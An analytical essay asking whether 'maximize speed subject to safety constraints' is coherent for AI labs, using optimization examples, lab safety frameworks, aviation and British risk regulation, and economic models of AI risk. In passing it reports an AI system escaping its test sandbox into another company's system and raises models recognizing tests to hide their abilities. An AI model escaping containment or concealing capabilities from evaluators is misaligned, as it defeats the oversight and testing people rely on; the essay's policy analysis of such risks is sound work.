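# Is "maximize speed subject to safety constraints" a coherent policy for AI labs?

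## What the policy says and the terms needed to test it

A company that follows the policy "maximize speed subject to safety constraints" builds more capable AI systems as quickly as it can, provided that the risk stays within limits. Leaders of several AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have described their approach in roughly these terms.

Engineers and economists routinely maximize one quantity while keeping another below a limit. It is less clear that AI development can be handled this way. Nobody understands the harms of advanced AI well, some of them may appear long after the decision that caused them, and the company that estimates them also gains from speed.

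### How lab leaders put it

The most literal version of the policy comes from Safe Superintelligence Inc., a startup whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Its founders, including OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, want their systems to improve "as fast as possible" provided that safety always stays ahead. *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (Constellation Research, 19 June 2024) includes their statement.

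Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter in September 2026, telling the broadcaster CBS, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." According to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, he added that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready or deliver anything unsafe. Nvidia mostly sells the chips that labs train on, so Huang speaks here more as a supplier to AI labs than as a competitor.

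OpenAI puts more weight on the safety half of the policy. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities and that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. He added that if labs cannot meet certain safety bars without slowing capability growth, the bars should come first. This ordering makes safety a constraint and not just one consideration among several, because no gain in speed can justify missing a bar. The emphasis on speed had returned by 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

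Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in September for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Pacing differs from the policy, under which a lab slows down only when it reaches a limit.

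The statements all combine speed with a safety limit, but the limits differ. Safe Superintelligence compares safety with capabilities, which have no common unit. Huang refers to what a company ships, and Lehane to "unacceptable" risk. None of the statements includes a number, though the labs' published safety frameworks go some way towards turning them into conditions someone could check.

### Three meanings of speed

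"Speed" is equally ambiguous. It can mean capability growth, which is how fast a lab's best models improve, whether or not anyone outside the lab uses them. It can mean time to release, which is how long a lab takes to get a new model to customers. Or it can mean lead over rivals, which is how far a lab or country is ahead of its closest competitor.

A limit on one of these can leave the others unaffected. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports Huang's advice that labs that cannot control their models shouldn't ship them. A lab could follow that advice while its capabilities grew just as fast internally. Harm can also occur before release. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for testing it, during an evaluation and got into another company's system. A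 rule about shipping would not have prevented this. Altman's own stated condition covers training as well as deployment. It says OpenAI should do neither without a credible safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Lead over rivals is different again because it is relative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI. That claim only makes sense if capability growth and lead are separate. When every lab slows together, growth falls but their ranking can stay the same, whereas a lab that slows alone loses some of both growth and lead. Amodei also treats the American lead as a limit on how much democracies can slow down, because if they slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects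 that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) conceded that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A lab that aims for a bigger lead may therefore speed up capability growth across the field and increase the risk that its own limits are supposed to contain.

An instruction to maximize speed therefore has to specify one measure of speed. The choice matters because each measure can encourage a different odd behaviour. A lab could increase its number of releases by splitting one model into five small updates, or increase its lead by hindering its rivals.

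### The policy as an optimization problem

A constrained optimization problem has an objective, which is the quantity the decision-maker wants to maximize, and a constraint, which is a condition every acceptable choice must meet. The choices that meet the constraint form the feasible set, and the solution is the choice in that set that scores highest on the objective.

Suppose an imaginary lab measures its speed as v, the number of models it releases in a year. With more releases, each model gets a smaller share of the year's testing, so suppose each release carries a 0.2% times v chance of severe harm. More releases also mean more occasions for harm, so the chance over the year is roughly 0.2% times v squared. That is about 0.2% for one release, 0.8% for two, and 1.8% for three. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real lab.

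Now let the lab adopt a risk limit, the most risk it allows itself, of 1% a year. Its problem is:

maximize v, subject to 0.002 × v² ≤ 0.01

Dividing both sides by 0.002 gives v² ≤ 5. The feasible set is every rate from zero to √5, and the solution is the highest of these rates, about 2.24 releases a year (roughly nine in four years).

The limit in this example is binding, meaning that loosening it would raise speed. The shadow price is the rate of that increase. For any limit L, the fastest allowed rate v is the square root of L/0.002, and the slope of that curve is 1/(0.004 × v). At 2.24 releases, the slope is about 112 releases per unit of probability, or 1.1 releases per percentage point of allowed risk. That figure applies only to small changes in the limit. Because the curve flattens, raising the limit from 1% to 2% adds about 0.93 of a release.

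| Risk limit per year | Most releases per year | Shadow price (releases per extra percentage point) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1% | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 2% | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| 4% | 4.47 | 0.56 |

A tight limit has a high shadow price, so the strictest lab in the example also gains the most from a small relaxation.

Suppose instead that the lab has only enough computing power for two releases a year. Its risk is 0.8%, so the 1% limit is slack and the shadow price is zero. As long as chips, money or talent limit a lab's speed, it will act the same whether its policy is "as fast as possible, subject to safety limits" or just "as fast as possible". An outsider can't tell which policy the lab is following, so a good record of compliance proves very little.

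Several signs suggest that limits began to bind in 2026. Lehane wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress", which is close to a definition of a binding limit. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI acknowledged in September that the industry has not solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

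A lab can also speed up by improving its safeguards while keeping the same risk limit. If better safeguards halve the 0.2% to 0.1%, the 1% limit allows 3.16 releases a year. Doubling the limit to 2% without better safeguards also allows 3.16. An outsider who counts releases can't tell which change a lab made, although the lab that doubled its limit is running twice the risk.

That bears on a dispute about OpenAI's November proposal. Altman said that limits on superintelligence can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's piece, read such an evolving limit as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That reading is too quick, because Altman's limit is on capability, and a capability limit can rise while the risk limit stays the same, provided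 that the safeguards really have improved. But Downes has a point if the risk limit is never specified, because a lab could then say "our confidence has grown" whether its safeguards had improved or it had accepted more risk.

A more realistic version of the problem uses a chance constraint, which is a rule that the probability of a bad outcome must not exceed a stated number. The imaginary lab's 1% limit is one, and it applies equally to every severe harm, whether a hundred people die or a million.

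A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a series of choices. At each step, the decision-maker observes the current situation and picks an action, which brings a reward and a cost and changes the odds of what comes next. The best plan has the highest expected total reward of any plan that keeps expected total cost under a set limit. For a lab, the reward might be capability gained, the cost might be expected damage, and the situation might include the quality of its safeguards.

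### Four senses of "coherent"

People who call the policy coherent or incoherent may be judging whether the problem it poses has a solution, whether the choices it leads to are consistent with each other, whether someone could carry it out with the knowledge available, or whether the party in charge has reason to carry it out. All four need to be tested, since a policy can meet the first two conditions and still be one that a company cannot or will not carry out.

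The example has a solution, 2.24 releases a year, but it would have none if risks unrelated to releases exceeded the limit on their own. Suppose thieves might steal the lab's models and cause severe harm with them, and this adds 1.2% a year to the risk however slowly the lab releases. The lab would then break the 1% limit even with zero releases. The feasible set would be empty, so no speed would count as "as fast as the limit allows".

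The lab's choices are consistent if a single plan could contain them all. For example, the lab might decide in January to rule out a third release in December because it would break the limit, then approve that release in December without having learned anything new. Each decision might look defensible on its own, but together they are inconsistent.

For the policy to be workable with available knowledge, the lab has to know the 0.2% figure at least approximately. If the true figure is 0.8%, a lab that makes 2.24 releases a year in good faith is running a 4% risk and reporting 1%. The instruction still has a correct answer, but the lab has no way to find it.

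Lehane concedes that frontier labs "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", so the labs that face the shadow price, and therefore have a motive to loosen the limit, can also change it. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reported Altman as saying he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop. He may well be sincere, but his assurance covers only his own willingness, and the other labs are the harder problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that the pace may soon demand a slowdown that no single lab is in a position to begin alone. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, similarly observes that Amodei's proposed limits depend on industry-wide coordination.

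In the running example, if a rival with the same technology adopts a 2% limit, it makes 3.16 releases a year, compared with this lab's 2.24. The lab then has a reason to revise its own limit that is unrelated to how dangerous its models are.

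## The case for setting safety limits and then going as fast as they allow

Competition might also improve safety. When Anthropic announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that other leading labs would adopt similar limits and start a "race to the top", competing to solve the safety problems holding up their next models.

### Why defenders prefer a limit

Anthropic reasoned that a lab which has to pause until it solves a safety problem gains a reason to solve it, "as a way to unlock further scaling". Scaling means making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms. At the imaginary lab with the 1% risk limit, a safety team that halved the risk of each release would give the people who want to sell the models nearly one extra release a year. Without the limit, the same work would make releases safer but no more frequent.

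A safety limit gives a lab a reason to improve its safeguards only while the limit is slowing it down, and only if improving them is an easier way to speed up than loosening the limit. Even then, the lab gets to speed up by passing a test, which may not be the same as making the model safe.

Defenders also worry about the harm caused by delay. Altman and Brockman wrote that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. If so, delaying a treatment by a year harms the people who die during that year. A general slowdown holds up harmless systems along with dangerous ones, whereas a lab with a safety limit holds up only the models that fail its tests. In its policy, Anthropic (2023) described its goal as enabling the safe use of more dangerous models, not prohibiting them, partly because such models might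 help prevent catastrophes.

A limit is also easier to write down and check than a weighing of risks and benefits. For that, a lab would have to put a value on getting a cancer treatment two years early, estimate the chance that its model helps someone start an epidemic, and express both in the same unit. Two honest auditors could disagree about every line of that calculation. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, one sign that a model needed stronger safeguards was a 50% success rate on a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Auditors can rerun a test like that and agree on whether the model reached 50%, even if they think that is the wrong figure. The lab still has to weigh risks and benefits to choose the threshold, but it can do this in advance instead of at every release.

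### From a threshold to a pause

The lab first sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it says it will require stronger safeguards. It tests its models for that ability as it trains them. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are in place, the lab holds the model back until they are.

Anthropic based its thresholds on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at the second of its AI Safety Levels. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act and copy itself autonomously. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before training a third-level model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals were unlikely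 to steal the model. Before deploying one, it would also need world-class experts to attack the model's safeguards and fail to get seriously dangerous help.

A model can cross a threshold between one test and the next, so Anthropic built in a buffer. It tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the level of effective compute that worried it.

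Suppose the tests trigger at 100 units of effective compute and the danger level is 600. A model at 99 units doesn't trigger them, and the lab next tests it at 396. The tests now trigger at about two-thirds of the danger level, which leaves the lab some room to finish its assessment. This works only if ability grows fairly smoothly with compute and the tests bring out everything the model can do. Anthropic admitted that nobody could put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities. It also planned to test every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning (extra training on narrower material).

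If the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". If a model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It expected the third-level requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

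OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later. OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It planned to grade each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and only models whose risk was high or lower could "be developed further". If a model's risk stayed critical, OpenAI would focus on solving the safety problem and resume work on capabilities only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe.

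Release and training therefore had different limits. OpenAI would not release a model whose remaining risk was high, but could keep making it more capable. The limits would delay releases well before they slowed capability growth.

Both labs later changed their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April of that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only two thresholds, High and Critical, and tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI would not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the word "sufficiently" leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies the rule. At Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a suitable standard.

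OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds show how concrete this kind of rule can be. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI uses it to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. At that pace a generation might take four weeks, so OpenAI could have trained three or four before it had enough evidence to stop. OpenAI labels the speed test a lagging indicator, so it needs the research-scientist test as an earlier warning.

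### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

In their post of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for all leading labs. Downes quotes them as calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for a requirement that labs demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

The requirement to demonstrate safeguards carries over from the earlier frameworks, but the limit on capability relative to people is new. Under those frameworks, a lab with good enough safeguards could make its models as capable as it liked. OpenAI now argues that even perfect alignment might not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

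Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not propose a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for labs that break the rules. The company did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

It has, however, suggested a unit. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually appears, p₂ to the next, and so on for N words, its perplexity is:

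exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gave them one in four would score 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants labs to use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed it as a good candidate for one such metric and quoted a response from Tenobrus, who works at the AI evaluation group METR. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity is exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than measuring computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

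I would expect two difficulties.

The score describes a base model, before further training turns it into a reasoning system or an agent. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Perplexity also compares models with each other, so someone would still have to decide which score means a model is too far ahead of people.

OpenAI wants the limits to be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind. According to Constantin, the company said its own pause in training that September came "at a real competitive cost".

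### The aviation model

When Anthropic announced its 2023 policy, it compared the approach to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. Aviation is the more useful comparison because its regulators quantify acceptable risk.

The number comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one accident per billion hours. Regulators call a failure this rare "extremely improbable", and engineers don't expect to see one in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of one type (Sassofia, 2024).

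An imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A fault that occurs once per billion hours has about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet. But if all 100 faults are exactly that common, the expected number of accidents is nine. The limit on each fault is strict partly because there are so many possible faults.

Engineers can't check such a number by counting failures in service, since this fleet would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours. They calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once per 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. This calculation is badly wrong if one fault can disable both. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, no single failure should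 prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely. Designers also have to assume further failures on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable.

Setting safety limits and then going as fast as they allow works in aviation because engineers know most of the ways a pump or a sensor can fail, and have long records of how often each failure happens. An outside certifier also has to accept the manufacturer's calculation of the risk of failure before an airliner can carry passengers. The certifier holds competing manufacturers to the same standard, so none of them can get ahead by adopting a looser limit. Within the limit, they can develop aircraft as fast as they like.

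### What the policy needs from AI

AI developers have much less information to work from than aircraft testers. Anthropic compared its policy to aircraft testing, but conceded in the same document that its approach involved "building the airplane while flying it", because its higher safety levels describe systems that nobody has built yet. A policy like this works only if severe harm comes through an ability that someone has thought to test for. OpenAI called its 2023 list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive". Its 2025 criteria narrow its focus further, since it tracks a danger most closely only if it can measure the ability involved and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A large harm that builds up slowly and could still be repaired does not qualify.

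The tests also have to give warning in time. That becomes harder if a model can recognize a test and hide what it can do, a possibility Anthropic raised in 2023. OpenAI's 2025 answer was either to find tests that overcome this problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The second option is sensible, but it means the lab is again relying on judgement instead of measurement.

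The policy also requires safeguards that are good enough and a way to show that they are. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". If that is still true when a lab reaches a threshold, keeping its word would mean stopping for an unknown length of time. Adding more safeguards may also help less than it does in aircraft. If the same trick gets past both a model's training to refuse dangerous requests and a separate misuse filter, multiplying their failure rates underestimates the chance that both fail.

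Without an outside certifier, the lab also has to hold itself back when doing so is expensive. OpenAI's 2023 framework included independent audits, but the company's own leaders made the final decision, which its board could overrule. Anthropic could conclude that a test had been too cautious, write a new one and continue training, although its board had to approve the change. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Each of these provisions has a reasonable purpose, since tests can be wrong and emergencies happen, but they are safe only if the people applying them will not use them to avoid an inconvenient pause.

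Finally, the policy requires a lab to treat all risk below the limit as acceptable. The lab in the running example could make two releases a year at a 0.8% risk of severe harm. If it goes as fast as its 1% limit allows, it will make 2.25 releases a year and accept the full 1% risk.

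## The case for weighing speed against risk instead of capping risk

The imaginary lab's 1% limit sets the same pace however bad a severe harm would be, and whether the lab's models cure diseases or write adverts. Critics who think like economists think this is a mistake. They would have the lab speed up until one more release adds as much expected harm as benefit, so the right pace would depend on how useful the releases are and how bad the harm would be.

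### Putting a price on harm

Count the benefit of one release as 1, and suppose a severe harm costs as much as 100 releases are worth. At v releases a year the chance of harm is 0.002 × v², so the expected cost is 100 times that, or 0.2 × v². The lab's problem becomes:

maximize v − 0.2 × v²

At a pace of v releases a year, one more release brings a benefit of 1 and adds about 0.4 × v to the expected harm. The best pace is 2.5 releases a year, where the two are equal and the risk is 1.25%. If the harm is as bad as losing the benefit of H releases, the best pace is 250/H releases a year. For a harm as bad as losing 1,000 releases, that is 0.25 releases a year, or one every four years, at a risk of about 0.01%.

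The 1% limit gives 2.24 releases in both cases. If the harm would cancel the benefit of 100 releases, the net benefit is 1.24, close to the best possible 1.25. If it would cancel the benefit of 1,000 releases, the lab complies fully with its limit but produces 10 releases' worth of expected harm and only 2.24 releases' worth of benefit.

Every binding limit on risk also implies how much weight a lab gives to catastrophe relative to the benefits of speed, even if nobody there has worked it out. The shadow price of the 1% limit was about 112 releases per unit of probability, so a lab that weighed benefits against risk and treated a catastrophe as equal to losing 112 releases would choose the same pace. A 4% limit implies that a catastrophe is equal to losing only 56.

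### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied this kind of weighing to humanity as a whole. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% for each year that society uses it, but that each year also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep going as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6. If δ is 1%, another year of AI brings an expected loss equivalent to 6% of consumption and a gain of 10%, so society should use it. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should never start. Jones calls both rates "completely made up", and nobody knows the true rate well enough to say whether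 it is low enough to justify using AI.

As people get richer, extra money does less for them and they have more to lose by dying. In the 1% case, society should stop once v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society would then run the AI for 40 years, until people consumed 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper bound, and the best run lasts only 4.5 years, raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% risk of extinction.

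Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk that would be worth accepting.

| What society gains from AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 27% |
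| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, with more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved, with more weight on the future | 99% | 91% | 91% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption barely changes the answer, because people are already fairly close to the upper bound on wellbeing. Longer lives change it a great deal, because deaths prevented by better medicine are measured in the same units as deaths from extinction, so preventing them doesn't lose value as people get richer.

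Jones counts people not yet born as well as those alive today, though he usually discounts the future. Giving the future more weight leads society to accept less risk if AI only makes people richer, because extinction would destroy more, but far more risk if AI also lengthens lives, because future people would live longer too. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people instinctively disagree, and that a planner who shared their instincts would accept less risk.

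Both of Jones's models leave out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include this option, and corrected code from August 2025 showed that a pause is sometimes optimal. Jones also cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that slower adoption can be best when some of the harm is irreversible.

### Bostrom on when to launch

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so delaying a technology that could prevent deaths also has victims.

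In his simplest case, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching beats never launching when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below 97%. The limit is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

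Bostrom then lets the lab, or the world, choose a launch date. The average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting, while safety work lowers the risk from the launch. If launching today would carry a 20% risk and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, or 3.9 years if safety work halves the risk each year. Delays in the model are mostly short because safety work either makes the launch safe enough quickly or lowers the risk so slowly that waiting isn't worth the deaths.

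The discount rate matters almost as much as lifespan. With a 50% starting risk and safety improving by only 1% a year, the best plan in the model is to launch at once. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the year before, the best plan is to wait 29 years, because the distant centuries of life that justified the risk count for little.

Bostrom also separates the time it takes to build a superintelligence from the time between building and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In the terms used earlier, that means rapid capability growth and a slow release. This approach works better if most of the danger comes at deployment than if systems can escape during testing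 or be stolen.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who already exist. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people would. Counting possible future people could reverse the conclusion. Bostrom did count them in a 2003 paper, where he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In the 2026 paper he leaves that perspective for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still read it as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so on Bostrom's figures he has more to gain from an early launch than a younger critic would, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

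Jones's 4.9% and Bostrom's 97% are limits on how much risk from AI would be worth accepting, not estimates of how dangerous AI is. Most of the gap between them comes from different assumptions about how much longer the survivors would live.

### What happens to a safety gain

A lab with a binding limit on risk uses every improvement in safety to go faster. When research halves the risk at any given pace, the imaginary lab goes from 2.24 releases a year to 3.16, and its risk stays at 1%. This looks like a strong reason to weigh speed against risk instead of capping risk.

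But weighing does worse on risk in this example. With the harm weighted at 100, the best pace doubles from 2.5 releases to 5, and the risk doubles from 1.25% to 2.5%. Each release now carries less expected harm, so the lab makes more of them, and the extra releases add more risk than the safety gain removes. The expected benefit also rises, from 1.25 to 2.5. Someone who accepts the weight of 100 should welcome the change, but someone who cares mainly about avoiding the catastrophe should not.

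This result assumes that a fifth release in a year is worth as much as the first. If instead each doubling of the number of releases adds the same benefit, a lab that weighs speed against risk will speed up by about 41% when the risk per release halves, and its total risk will not change. If extra releases lose their value even faster than that, the lab will speed up less and its total risk will fall. A lab with a binding risk cap will always speed up until its total risk is back at the cap.

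In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the benefit of a single safety breakthrough goes entirely to speed. Whenever some waiting is worthwhile, his formula for the best launch date implies that the risk on that date is:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The starting risk does not appear in the formula. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, whether it started at 80% or 40%. A breakthrough that halved the starting risk from 80% to 40% would bring the launch forward from 13.8 years to 7.3 without changing the risk at launch.

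Lasting improvements in the rate of safety progress lower the risk at launch, because each extra month of waiting then removes more danger. Using a fuller version of the model and a starting risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a risk at launch of 20.6% when safety improves by 10% a year, 4.2% at 50% a year and 1.3% at 90%. On this model, funding a lasting speed-up in safety research therefore looks better than funding one clever fix.

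How much risk is worth taking also depends on the decision-maker's interests. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques "may not always reduce existential risk", because it could lead such actors to launch sooner.

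So the objection applies both to capping risk and to weighing it against speed. A safety gain would reduce risk only if the lab tightened its limit whenever its safeguards improved, or kept its pace fixed.

### The price of catastrophe

A good reply from defenders of limits is that nobody agrees on how much risk extra speed is worth. Jones's estimates of the highest acceptable risk range from below 1% to 99%, depending on γ, lifespans and the weight given to the future. No test on an AI model would settle which of those values are right.

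The lab also has reason to give harm a low weight, because it earns the revenue from each release while most of the harm would fall on outsiders. It could cut that weight from 100 to 50 without misreporting any test results. Its best pace would then double to 5 releases a year, and its risk would rise fourfold, to 5%.

Uncertainty about how large the harm would be is a reason to go slower. If a lab thinks the harm is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000, it should plan on the average, 550, which gives about 0.45 releases a year. Averaging the release rates instead, 2.5 a year for a harm of 100 and 0.25 for 1,000, would be about three times too fast. An unsure lab should therefore act much more like one that expects the worse case, though a lab that wants to go faster can claim to be sure of the lower figure.

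Someone has to choose a limit too, and the 1% limit implies a weight of 112 on risk relative to speed. But the lab only has to settle that weight once, and outsiders who can measure the risk can check whether the lab stays within the limit, even if they don't accept the weight. It is better to set the limit by weighing speed against risk, and then use the limit to hold the lab to that decision.

### The British rule

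Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has for decades both capped risk and weighed costs against benefits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains why it uses neither method alone. Fixed limits can push regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, and weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on the risk one person can impose on another.

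HSE sorts risks into three regions. Above a ceiling, it rules out an activity whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. At the bottom is a region of risks so small that it usually asks for nothing more. In between, a firm may carry on only if it keeps the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which safety specialists shorten to ALARP. HSE treats its published figures as guidelines:

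| Risk | Level per year |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on a worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ceiling on the risk of death imposed on a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk of death, for either | 1 in 1 million |
| Ceiling on an accident at one major site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |

The last of these ceilings, which HSE proposes for a major chemical site beside a housing estate, is 0.02%. The imaginary lab's 1% limit is fifty times as high. HSE warns against applying its ceiling directly to very different hazards, but if the lab adopted it anyway, it could make one release about every three years.

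"Reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The firm weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to reduce it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the firm must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

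In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a firm adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under the British rule, the firm may have to adopt it even if the costs are several times the benefits. HSE has no formula for this multiple, but its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

If limited computing power restricts the imaginary lab to two releases a year, at a risk of 0.8%, the 1% limit gives it no reason to reduce the risk further. Suppose a new safeguard would halve that risk. It would remove a 0.4% chance of a harm as large as the benefit of 100 releases, so ordinary weighing would justify giving up as much as 0.4 of a release's benefit. If the lab multiplied expected harm by 3, it would have to adopt the safeguard even if that meant giving up 1.2 releases' worth of benefit,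 more than half its yearly output.

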